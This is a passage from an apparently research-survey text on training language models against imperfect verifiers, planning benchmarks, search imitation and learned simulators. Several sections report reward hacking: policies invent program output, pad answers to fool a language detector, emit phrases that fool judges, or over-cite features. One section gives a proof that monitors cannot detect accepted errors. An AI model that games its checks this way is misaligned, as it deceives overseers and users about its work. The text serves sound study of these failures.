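Before training, the two models, Qwen and OLMo, solved 20.6% and 16.2% of the problems. Random errors in the checker lowered final accuracy by a few points for Qwen and by more for OLMo. False negatives that followed a pattern did little harm because the policies learned to avoid them. In an extreme version, the checker rejected every answer written in English. Qwen began to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive words that made the language detector misidentify the language. Both still learned arithmetic, though later than usual.

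Patterned false positives did far more damage. When the checker accepted near misses, almost every answer passed by about step 50, so the advantages vanished and accuracy stopped improving. The two trigger words had very different effects because they led to different behavior. A policy rewarded for "Certainly" began its answer with the word and then solved the problem as usual, while one rewarded for "python" wrote a small program that it couldn't run and made up the output. For the example above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

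Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call the conditional advantage. They take all the answers that contain a trigger, compute the advantage that an exact checker would have given each one, and average the results. The value is positive if answers with the trigger are usually better than the others and negative if they are usually worse. They then trained a separate model for each of about 60 three-word phrases that the checker wrongly rewarded. Four examples illustrate the pattern:

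| Trigger phrase | Share of answers containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Frequent phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. With the phrase "reason step by", for example, the model ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. Rarer phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear, because correct answers without them earned more reward. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct reasoning, and accuracy levelled off once nearly every answer passed the verifier.

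The checker's initial error rate poorly predicted the outcome of training. Egashira and colleagues halved the interval of accepted near misses, so that the checker accepted only those on one side of the right answer. This change only removed errors, yet the results got worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the policy learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

The pattern of delay, plateau and collapse held across three random seeds and on a larger model, OLMo3-32B. But Egashira and colleagues wrote the error patterns by hand, and few real checkers accept everything that contains a given word. When the "python" error occurred only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it and trained almost normally.

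### What separates the two sets of results

Learned judges can be fooled by equally simple patterns. When Zhao and colleagues trained a policy against a judge that generic opening phrases could fool, 94.26% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:", according to Gupta and Joshi. *From Accuracy to Robustness* compared verifiers in training. With a fine-tuned generative judge, reward and true accuracy diverged near step 450, even though the judge had been more accurate on a fixed test set. They did not diverge with a discriminative verifier or a rule-based checker, although the rule-based checker's many false negatives lowered the final accuracy.

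Gupta and Joshi resolve most of the dispute by asking whether the policy can trigger the verifier's error at will. Random flips offer nothing to learn, so they mainly slow training. False positives that the policy can trigger may make training plateau or collapse. Some errors fall between these two cases because they follow a pattern but are specific to particular problems. In an experiment by C. Zhang, incomplete unit tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed held-out accuracy by only 0.20. Zhu and Kang, whose title calls noisy data "destructive", replaced reference answers with the model's own mistakes. The average loss on five mathematics benchmarks grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong references to 9.8 points with 100%, which is still far less than the collapse caused by "python".

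Whether a trigger is reachable depends on the policy as well as the verifier. Egashira and colleagues repeated their experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions. It never wrote "python" during training, so the error that had destroyed the other two models had no effect. Chance also matters. In an experiment by Gupta and Joshi, 5 of 10 runs against the same judge collapsed, mostly into empty outputs.

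Some results don't fit what J predicts. In Lv's experiment, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of the rewards flipped, although J was 0.4. Random errors can also damage abilities that the training task doesn't measure. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Cai and colleagues in which Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-C, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9 after training with noisy rewards.

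These failures of Llama models matter because most of the evidence comes from another family, Qwen. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Most tasks are mathematical, and few models exceed 32 billion parameters. Qwen models can improve even when rewards carry no information about correctness. When Rulin Shao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards, for which J is zero, its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models given random rewards improved little or got worse.

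One explanation for high MATH-500 scores after noisy training is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Other researchers point to details of the training algorithm or the strength of the starting model, and the question is not settled. In any case, such scores are weak evidence that the noise was harmless.

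### An experiment with a computable true reward

On most realistic tasks, researchers can't compute the true reward for every answer, so they detect exploitation of the verifier late or indirectly. Arunkumar and colleagues avoided this problem by using the access-control task from the previous section, where a program can score explanations exactly. The score combines precision (the share of cited features that matter to the decision) and recall (the share of deciding features that the explanation cites). The team built seven kinds of faulty verifier, trained a model of about 4 billion parameters against each, and also scored every explanation with the exact program.

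Before training, they also measured each verifier's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations. An exact verifier has a selection error of 0, and a coin flip has 0.5. The model started with a true score of 0.731. Where the table gives two final scores for one setting, each comes from a separate run.

| Training reward | Selection error | True score after training |
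|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Checks only whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Checks for the deciding features, ignores extra ones | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature with 5% probability | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature with 15% probability | 0.143 | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature with 30% probability | 0.308 | 0.641 |
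| Can't tell related features apart | 0.030 | 0.844 and 0.806 |
| Uses an outdated policy with one rule missing | 0.042 | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Language model reads the explanation | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The outdated policy's selection error is for the missing rule that changes the most decisions. The language model's value comes from the training cases, and the other values come from a separate set of test explanations.

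The policy trained on the two rewards that did not account for irrelevant features learned to cite too many of them, as the previous section described. Both rewards ended high while the true score fell.

Random misreading caused losses of similar size but looked quite different. With ten features, a 15% error rate per feature corrupts about 80% of explanations, and the true score ended below where it started. Noise this strong evidently did more than slow learning, which contradicts the simple J prediction, although J describes yes-or-no rewards and this reward is graded. The noisy reward also fell faster than the true score, so a developer watching the reward would have underestimated the model. The effect of noise also depended on the training method. Without a limit on the size of each update, a run with 15% noise collapsed to 0.083.

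The outdated policy often misjudged how good an explanation was but rarely misjudged which of two was better. GRPO compares answers with one another, so an error that shifts all scores in a group by the same amount cancels out. The same reasoning explains the result with the language-model judge. Its scores looked too generous at the start, and Arunkumar and colleagues informally expected the policy to exploit it. But it ranked explanations well, and the final true score of 0.865 was about the same as the 0.871 average of the exact runs. This was one run with one judge, so it shows only that a learned judge can be harmless.

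Across these runs, a simple formula fitted the damage, meaning the true score lost relative to training on the exact reward:

damage ≈ β × selection error × share of training steps with a usable signal

The constant β was 1.81 for verifiers that score too high on average and 0.77 for those that score too low. Verifiers that score too high therefore did about 2.3 times as much damage for the same amount of misranking. Arunkumar and colleagues fitted the formula to 13 runs after seeing the results, so the finding needed to be replicated.

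They repeated the experiment with different software and hardware and added a second model, Phi-3.5-mini. Checking only whether the cited features settle the decision lowered the true score in all ten new runs, and overgenerous verifiers again did more damage per unit of misranking. But the losses were smaller, between 0.017 and 0.096 compared with 0.218 in the original experiment, and the constants in the formula also changed. Differences in numerical precision and in the number of trained parameters did not explain the smaller losses. As predicted, Phi-3.5-mini lost more when it started out stronger, perhaps because a policy needs some skill before it can exploit a flaw. Its loss grew from 0.017 to 0.087 when better initial training raised its starting score from 0.672 to 0.764.

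The experiment covers only one kind of task and models of about 4 billion parameters. Training on 14 real access policies caused no measurable damage, because the task was too easy to provide much signal. The model that had learned to over-cite on artificial policies also over-cited on real ones, and it got the highest combined score there because citing nearly everything happened to score well on those policies.

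### When accepted errors multiply

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses training against a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer and always accepts the same wrong ones. Each answer is therefore correct, wrong but accepted, or rejected. Suppose the verifier accepts 50% of a policy's answers and 20% of those are wrong, so 40% of all answers are correct. If training raises the acceptance rate to 70%, but 45% of accepted answers are now wrong, the reward rises while accuracy falls to 38.5%.

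Let q be the wrong share of the accepted answers. For each group, let s be the direction in which to change the parameters to make that group more likely (formally, the gradient of the logarithm of its probability). The wrong share grows at a given moment exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q |s_H − s_G|² > 0

The first term, which can be positive or negative, measures whether a change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct answers. The second term is never negative and increases with q, so accepted errors can contribute to their own growth. The condition describes only the current moment, because all these quantities change during training.

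Moya and colleagues also prove that no monitor can detect wrongly accepted answers from the training record alone, because the verdicts, and therefore all the updates, are the same whether every accepted answer is correct or some are wrong. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on this record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking the loss of correct answers. The proof doesn't rule out noticing a suspicious habit, such as invented program output, but doing so requires some knowledge of correctness that the verifier didn't supply.

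*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studies which of the wrong answers a verifier accepts become more common during training. In theory, training to the optimum of a standard objective that penalises distance from the starting model moves probability from rejected to accepted answers, but does not change the ratio of wrong to correct answers among those accepted for each problem. In practice, however, training takes small steps on parameters that all problems share, so an update for one problem affects the others.

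A verifier's errors can do more harm when problems share the same wrong answer. In one experiment, a tiny network learned 64 single-digit multiplications from a verifier that accepted the correct product and one wrong number for each problem. The experiment varied only how many problems shared the same wrong number, so the number of errors stayed fixed. Before training, wrong answers held an average of 12.8% of the probability that the network gave to accepted answers on each problem. When each problem had its own wrong number, training reduced that share to 2.5% and accuracy reached 97.4%. When all problems had the same wrong number, the share ended at 16.0% and accuracy at 84.0%. The effect of sharing disappeared when each problem had separate parameters.

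When the verifier accepts a wrong answer on one problem, training makes that answer more likely on every problem, and a rejection makes it less likely. In a simplified version of the theory, a wrong answer gains on the correct one if the share of problems on which it is accepted exceeds the policy's current pass rate. An error accepted on 60% of problems would then become more common while the pass rate is 40% and less common once it reaches 80%. This fits some of the earlier evidence, since "python" passed on every problem, while a gap in one program's unit tests helps only on that program.

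The network is very small, however, and the results varied. With one wrong number shared by all problems, the final figures ranged from 2% to 56% across ten runs, and higher learning rates could make even narrowly accepted errors grow. More sharing led to more wrong answers at every learning rate where training remained stable. Li and colleagues also compared repairs to the verifier. Two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart.

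## When the policy absorbs the checker

Even a perfect checker can catch a policy's wrong answers only while the checker is running. Many developers use one to train a policy and then deploy the policy alone. The policy's reliability then depends on its weights, the numbers set during training that determine its output.

In the Blocksworld validator, one line of code checks that the robot hand is empty before it picks up a block. RLVR trains the policy only on the validator's verdicts, not on this code, and different strategies can earn the same verdicts. One policy might keep track of every block and search for a short plan. Another might first put all the blocks on the table and then build the goal towers from the bottom up, which always works in standard Blocksworld.

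These habits have different results when the problem changes. Suppose the table has room for only four blocks. A programmer can add this limit as a precondition, and the validator will reject every plan that breaks it. But the policy that starts by clearing everything onto the table may keep writing such plans.

A policy trained on a solver's outputs learns to predict the solver's text word by word. This makes it likely to write something that resembles a solution, but the training adds no step that blocks a wrong answer.

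### Compiling the verifier

*(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) describes the training of reasoning models as partially compiling the verifier's signal into the generator, the model that proposes answers. After training, a larger share of its proposals would pass the verifier, so the system needs fewer attempts. DeepSeek's R1 goes further and answers without any verifier.

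Training on a verifier's verdicts only partially compiles the verifier into the model, because it transfers only what the sampled answers happened to reveal, whereas a compiler translates every instruction in a program. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that the model must already produce a correct answer now and then, or the verifier has nothing to select. They also note that a model trained on problems of one size soon stops making good guesses on larger ones, so developers have to repeat the process for longer problems. They conclude that reasoning models are better generators but still need an external checker, as in the LLM-Modulo framework, if users want guarantees.

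Other researchers think training can also teach models a general skill of checking. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) cite Gandhi and colleagues, who credit the gains of reasoning models to habits such as verification and backtracking. A plausible mechanism is that first attempts at a hard problem are often wrong, so answers in which the model rechecks its work earn rewards more often, and training makes rechecking more common. The habit could then help on problems that have no checker.

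Dixit, Liang and Telang (2026), in *Project Aletheia*, fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on verified reasoning that shows how to detect a conflict and backtrack, instead of training it only on correct answers. However, *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026), which used nine tasks generated by fixed programs, found that fine-tuning on the programs' steps failed sharply for one class of procedures.

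A general checking skill would raise accuracy on unfamiliar problems, so researchers can test for it there. The skill would not restore soundness, because the network can still miss an error, just as a learned verifier can.

### Longer, renamed and impossible problems

Planning is a good way to test for such a skill, because researchers can change a problem's length or vocabulary and still check every plan exactly. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) ran such tests on o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model, in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*.

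| Problems | Number | Solved by o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | 600 | 97.8% |
| The same problems with disguised names | 600 | 52.8% |
| The same problems with random strings as names | 600 | 37.3% |
| Blocksworld, 6 to 20 blocks | 110 | 23.6% |
| Logistics | 200 | 94% |
| Logistics with random strings as names | 200 | 52% |

o1-preview was a big advance over the best earlier language model, which had solved 62.6% of the small Blocksworld problems and hardly any of the renamed ones. But renaming doesn't change a planning problem. Fast Downward, a classical planner that searches through possible actions, solved every problem in the sets of 600 and 200, renamed or not, in about an eighth of a second each. The larger Blocksworld problems needed at least 20 steps, and most of the ones o1-preview solved needed fewer than 28.

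The same team made 100 small Blocksworld problems impossible by adding a requirement that contradicted the rest of the goal. The model correctly called 27 of them unsolvable, but returned an empty plan for 19 and an invalid full plan for the other 54. With random names, it recognised only 16% of the impossible problems and declared 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible.

A plan validator only partly solves this. It will reject each bad plan it is given, but it can't establish that no valid plan exists. That requires a proof or an exhaustive search. This matters in computer security, where a defender may want to know that no sequence of actions lets an attacker in.

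Results for o1-preview are now mainly of historical interest. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested much stronger models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro from 2026, on 360 new tasks in eight domains, including Blocksworld tasks with hundreds of blocks. The models had no tools, and VAL checked every plan. The comparison included LAMA, a standard classical planner, and Scorpion Maidu and DecStar, which won two tracks of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

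| System | Tasks solved, original names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro support the idea that training can instil a fairly general planning skill. Its reasoning text shows that it often recognised four of the eight domains despite the random names, so memory of similar problems may have helped there. It never identified the other four, yet it solved only seven fewer tasks in them than with the original names, the same drop as in the four it recognised. If recognition explained most of its success, the drop should have been much larger in the unrecognised domains.

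The totals don't show the large differences between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 tasks about making sandwiches for children with different allergies, while the best classical planner solved 31. In Rovers, a domain about exploration vehicles, Gemini solved 16 tasks, while the classical planner LAMA solved 34. The classical planners ran on a single processor core for at most 30 minutes per task, while the language models needed large clusters of specialised chips.

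### More correct plans, none of them certified

Corrêa and colleagues note that a language model is not guaranteed to return only valid plans or to find a plan whenever one exists. They know that 245 of Gemini's plans were valid because they ran VAL on them. Someone who used the model without VAL would get the same 245 valid plans but no proof that any particular one was valid.

A policy can therefore be more accurate than an older system with an exact checker and still give a weaker guarantee. In Blocksworld, the 2024 LLM-Modulo system had a success rate of 82%, and o1-preview had one of 97.8%. If both rates held on a set of 1,000 problems, LLM-Modulo would return 820 plans, all valid under the action descriptions, and report failure on the other 180. If o1-preview answered every problem, it would return 978 valid plans and 22 invalid ones, without indicating which were invalid.

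Whether the older system or o1-preview is better depends on how much harm a bad plan does. If a valid plan earns 1 point, returning no plan earns 0 and an invalid plan loses c points, the older system scores 820 and o1-preview scores 978 − 22c. o1-preview, which has no checker, therefore scores higher as long as c is below about 7. It would usually be the better choice for drafting a travel itinerary, but even a much lower error rate might be too high for a plan that could destroy expensive equipment.

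A learned policy can also be combined with an exact verifier. When Valmeekam and colleagues put o1-preview in a loop with one, its success rate on the larger Blocksworld problems rose from 23.6% to 98.2% within seven rounds, and every plan the system returned was valid. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the same method raised the rate only from 12.7% to 43.6%, because the verifier can't supply a plan that the model doesn't find.

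### Imitating a search algorithm

Success on planning tasks doesn't show how a policy finds its plans. *Beyond Semantics* studied finding paths through mazes on a 30 by 30 grid, a task where a program can check the intermediate steps as well as the answer. The policy is meant to imitate A*, a classic search algorithm.

A* keeps a list of cells it has reached but not yet explored. For each cell, it adds the distance travelled so far to an estimate of the distance left to the goal, then explores the cell with the lowest total next. When it gets to the goal, it reads off the path. A trace of the search records every cell A* adds to the list and every cell it explores.

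Valmeekam and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch, each on 500,000 mazes with their search traces and correct paths. A program then replayed each trace that a trained network wrote for a new maze and marked it invalid if, for example, the network explored a wall or gave a final path that did not match its own search. For comparison, they trained other networks on paths alone or with traces that belonged to different mazes.

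| Type of maze | Trace in the training data | Correct paths | Share of correct paths with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | – |
| Without loops | For the same maze | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Without loops | For a different maze | 83.3% | 0% |
| Cave-like, with loops | For the same maze | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Cave-like, with loops | For a different maze | 89.1% | 0% |

Writing a trace before the answer helped a great deal, but the trace did not have to be about the maze being solved. On cave-like mazes, models trained on irrelevant traces did much better than models trained on correct ones. Even when the training traces were correct, almost a fifth of the correct paths on these mazes came with an invalid search.

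The networks also lacked the generality of A*. The one trained on correct traces for mazes without loops solved none of the cave-like mazes, although A* handles both kinds without modification. In another experiment, the training traces were between 1,000 and 3,500 tokens long. On new mazes within this range, the network found a correct path 67.8% of the time, and 87.9% of those paths had valid traces. On mazes that required 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, these figures fell to 16.2% and 51.8%.

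Reinforcement learning improved the paths without making the traces more reliable. On cave-like mazes, the network trained on correct traces went from 56.2% correct paths to 89.1%, while the share of those paths with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. On mazes without loops, validity stayed at about 98%. The reward depended only on the answer, so the network got no extra reward for keeping its search valid.

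The experiment shows that text in the form of a search can fail to record how the network reached its answer. However, the validity test is strict, since one bad operation invalidates a whole trace. The results also don't rule out internal search, because a network that writes an irrelevant trace and then a correct path must find the path somehow. Fine-tuning Qwen3 8B, a general language model, gave largely similar results, but these may not carry over to frontier models, whose free-form reasoning no program can replay. Kambhampati calls such intermediate text "mumblings", according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026).

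This weakens one argument that reasoning models have learned to check, namely that they often write that they are verifying something. Accuracy on unfamiliar problems, such as the renamed planning tasks, is better evidence.

### Chess without looking ahead

Chess engines such as Stockfish choose moves by searching through a huge number of continuations. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss and colleagues, 2024) trained a transformer on Stockfish's evaluations so that it could choose moves without searching. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), a separate project, describes that transformer's play as grandmaster-level. A network can therefore absorb much of a search algorithm's strength.

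In most positions, Stockfish's evaluation isn't guaranteed to be correct, because it stops searching long before the end of the game and estimates who is ahead. But when it finds a forced checkmate, it has an answer to every defence, and anyone can play through the variations to confirm it. A network that gives a move a 99% chance of winning provides no variations to check, even if the move does force mate.

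Some positions are also difficult for any network that judges a single board at a time. A player can claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time. If the network's input leaves out the earlier moves, it can't detect that a strong-looking move allows this claim, and it may turn a win into a draw. Completely won positions can also be difficult, because when many moves lead to a win, their predicted values are all close to 100% and small prediction errors determine which one the network plays. The network may then move its pieces back and forth instead of finishing the game. A search program can keep a record of past positions and prefer the shortest mate.

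### The majority answer as the reward

In the cases so far, an outside program supplied the verdicts or the solutions. Some training methods instead let the policy's own answers determine the reward. In the most common version, the policy answers a question several times, and every answer that matches the most frequent one earns a reward of 1. If five of eight answers are 12 and three are 15, each 12 is rewarded even if the right answer is 15.

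He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where this leads. Let p be the probability of the majority answer, and let β be the weight of the penalty for moving away from the current policy. With the reward held fixed, the best policy gives the majority answer the probability

p* = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Each update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If that factor is 2, an answer that starts at 60% rises to 75%, then 86%, then 92%. Real training moves only part of the way at each step, but in the same direction. As long as the majority answer stays the same, its probability approaches 100%. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so the method strengthens the majority answer even when it is wrong.

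To see this on individual problems, He and colleagues trained a small Qwen model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, using a related reward for confident answers. In 22 cases, the model only became more certain of its initial answer, right or wrong. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

When trained on a large set of about 17,000 problems, the same model at first matched or beat the accuracy achieved by training with correct answers on three mathematics benchmarks. Then accuracy fell while the majority reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi report that in one such run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps.

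Growing agreement alone can cause such a fall. Suppose the correct answer is 9 and the policy never finds it. At first, three of its eight answers are 7 and the other five are all different. The three 7s wrongly earn a reward, but the other five answers correctly earn nothing, so five of the eight rewards are right. Once all eight answers are 7, every reward is wrong, although the majority answer hasn't changed. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, yet 92% of the rewards were. Reward accuracy was that high because the policy's wrong answers disagreed with each other, and training steadily reduces that disagreement.

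He and colleagues also tried four rewards based on the model's confidence in its own words. Each eventually failed, in different ways. One multiplied the probabilities of all the words in an answer, which favours short answers, and the model's answers became too short. Two others averaged the model's uncertainty over the words of an answer, and the model padded its answers with predictable repetition. Even with the most stable settings the team found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The timing of the collapse depended heavily on the starting model. With the majority reward, a Llama base model collapsed by step 40, while a Qwen model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout the run.

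### Why small sets can still help

The same reward can be useful on a small set of problems. The small Qwen model did not collapse in 600 training steps on 32 or 128 problems, but it did on 512 or more. He and colleagues repeated the runs with 32 and 512 problems using three random seeds and got the same result each time. They suggest that training on a few problems changes the policy only locally. The policy moved about twice as far from its starting point with 512 problems as with 32.

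This lets a model train on the test questions, without their answers, just before answering them. Training on the 40 problems of the 2023 AMC competition improved the model's accuracy on those problems and on the 2024 AIME. Gupta and Joshi cite a larger gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 12.9 to 40.2 on the 2024 AIME. Part of that gain could come from memorization, as with this model's MATH-500 scores.

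Accuracy can rise even if the policy learns nothing correct from the training problems. He et al. picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 training steps, its majority answers to these problems were all wrong, yet it had improved on both the AMC and the AIME. They attribute the improvement to the model becoming more decisive in general, which helps on other problems where its preferred answer is correct. Learning to write answers in the expected format may also contribute. Either way, the gain comes from using existing knowledge more consistently.

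Training on self-generated rewards can reduce the number of problems a policy can solve even when its average accuracy holds steady or improves. In a study covered by Gupta and Joshi's survey, accuracy on a single attempt stayed the same or rose, but across three models the policies lost 21.6% of problems and newly learned only 0.7%. A policy that always gives its most likely answer scores well on problems where that answer is right, but on other problems it no longer produces the occasional correct answer that a checker could have picked out.

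When answers are easy to check, asking the model to check its own can work better than counting votes. He et al. tried this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one takes only a little arithmetic. The model's verdicts on its own solutions served as the reward. The share of correct rewards dropped near step 200 but then recovered, and true accuracy kept rising. An instruction-tuned Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. The base version learned with only one of two wordings of the checking prompt. This supports the idea that policies can usefully check their own answers, at least for simple arithmetic, although the verdicts were still sometimes wrong.

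A little outside information also helps. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse if the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not if they chose them at random. In another, the majority answer could earn a reward only if a Lean proof confirmed it. One of the resulting models averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 after training with the correct answers.

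## Learned simulators

Checking a plan requires knowing what each action will do. A simulator predicts this by taking a state and an action and returning the next state, so a planner can test thousands of plans without carrying any of them out. Its predictions matter most for plans nobody has tried, because there is no record of how those turn out.

### Rules, equations and learned predictions

The Blocksworld validator contains an exact simulator. The rules of Blocksworld define what happens when the hand picks up a block, so a program that applies them correctly always computes the right next state. Other rule-based environments, such as chess, can be simulated exactly for the same reason.

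A physical simulator is an approximation. A numerical weather model divides the atmosphere into cells several kilometres wide and uses equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture to calculate how each cell changes. Its forecasts can be badly wrong because it uses simplified formulas for processes smaller than a cell, such as the growth of a cloud, and starts from an imperfect estimate of the current weather. But it applies the same equations to every input, including weather that has never occurred.

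A learned simulator is a network trained to reproduce recorded states or another simulator's outputs. No rule or equation constrains its predictions on inputs unlike its training data. It may still be right on such inputs if it has learned a relationship that holds more widely, but this has to be tested.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a compromise in which a language model writes a program that simulates the environment, because asking the model itself to predict every next state is very slow. The program may contain wrong rules, but it applies them consistently, and people can read it and test it against recorded transitions.

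### How one-step errors add up

The simulation lemma bounds the error in a plan's predicted value when the model of the environment is slightly wrong. Suppose a plan earns between 0 and 1 points at every step, and points earned t steps from now count γ^t as much as points earned now, for some γ below 1. The total is then at most 1/(1 − γ), which researchers call the effective horizon. For γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100.

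Let ε be the one-step model error. For every state and action, the probability that the model gives to any set of next states must be within ε of the true probability. If the model predicts the points correctly in each state, a standard form of the lemma is

|predicted value − true value| ≤ γε / (1 − γ)²

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits the lemma to Kearns and Singh and notes that the bound grows with the square of the effective horizon. The model can make an error at any step, and that error can make the predicted points wrong for every later step.

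For example, a machine earns 1 point at each step while it works, and after each step it breaks down for good with probability ε. A model trained on records in which the machine never failed predicts that it will run forever. With discount factor γ, the predicted value is 1/(1 − γ), but the true value is 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

| Effective horizon | One-step error ε | Predicted value | True value | Actual error | Lemma's bound on the error |
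|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10 | 9.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 100 | 91.0 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 1% | 100 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 99 |

In the last row, a 1% error per step makes the model overestimate the machine's value by a factor of two. The bound of 99 is nearly useless because no plan can earn more than 100. The actual error is smaller than the bound because a broken machine can't break again. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) derives a tight bound that grows less than proportionally with the one-step error. The actual error in this example does too, growing only by a factor of 5.5 when the one-step error grows by a factor of ten.

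The lemma covers every plan, but only if ε bounds the error for every state and action. An exact simulator has ε = 0. For a network, tests usually measure the average error on recorded cases, which can be tiny even if the network is completely wrong about some unrecorded state. The survey also gives a version for average errors. It adds a term for how much the policy under evaluation differs from the one that collected the data, so the bound gets weaker as plans move further from those in the data.

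### Why planners find the errors

A planner chooses the plan with the highest predicted value. A plan can score highly because it is good or because the model overestimates it. Suppose 1,000 plans are all worth 50 points, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5. The chosen plan's predicted value will average about 66, compared with about 58 if there are only 10 plans. The model has no overall bias, but choosing the highest prediction selects for overestimates, and searching more plans selects for larger ones.

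Favourable errors can also create shortcuts. In the Blocksworld problem from the first section, C sits on A, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The correct plan takes six steps. Suppose a learned simulator was trained only on records of sensible plans, in which the hand never pulls a block out from under another. It might predict that pulling out a lower block works like any other pick-up and leaves the remaining blocks in place. A four-step plan then seems to succeed: pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B. A planner looking for the shortest plan would choose it over the correct one, although VAL would reject it at step three.

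Unfavourable errors usually do less harm. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a good plan will fail, the planner can often find another.

An overoptimistic simulator can even be useful when failed plans do little harm. *Reinforcement Learning* describes WorldCoder, a system in which a language model writes and revises a simulator while an agent explores the real environment. The system favors simulators that predict a plan will earn rewards. If the agent tries the plan and finds no rewards, the failure reveals an error in the simulator.

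### Removing the strongest storms

Weather forecasting provides the best measurements of how well learned simulators perform in unfamiliar conditions, because detailed records go back decades and every forecast can soon be checked against the actual weather. No planner is choosing among actions, so these measurements show ordinary prediction errors but not the extra harm done when a planner selects actions using wrong predictions.

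Learned weather models typically predict the atmosphere 6 or 12 hours ahead, then use each prediction as the input for the next. Most of them learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. They can run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than leading numerical models, according to Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*

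Sun and colleagues tested whether such a model can forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. They trained the model FourCastNet from scratch on five versions of the ERA5 data for 1979–2015, five times on each:

- all the data
- the data without any sample in which tropical air pressure fell below 988 hectopascals, which removed roughly the Category 3 to 5 cyclones and a quarter of the samples
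- a control set of the same reduced size that kept all the strong cyclones
- two sets without the strong cyclones of one region, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic

The models then forecast 20 storms from 2018 to 2023. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, and the pressure in each of these fell below 970 hectopascals, roughly Category 5 in this dataset.

The models trained on all the data and on the control set did fairly well, though they tended to underestimate the storms. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, the pressure fell below 970 hectopascals in almost all of their forecasts. In forecasts from the models trained without strong cyclones, it stayed above 980 throughout the five days. When Sun and colleagues started the forecasts from a storm that was already very strong, these models predicted that it would weaken. Nothing in their output indicated a problem, and they matched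 the other models on global weather, weaker cyclones and storm tracks, so standard accuracy tests would have missed the failure.

Training on strong storms from elsewhere helped if the same physical processes drove them. Models trained without one region's strong cyclones forecast that region's Category 5 storms much better than models trained without any strong cyclones. All the training sets also included storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these did not help. Different physical processes drive those storms, so their winds and pressure are related differently.

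The forecasts also broke a physical law that cyclones approximately obey. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the pressure force towards a cyclone's centre balances the forces that come from the storm's and the Earth's rotation:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

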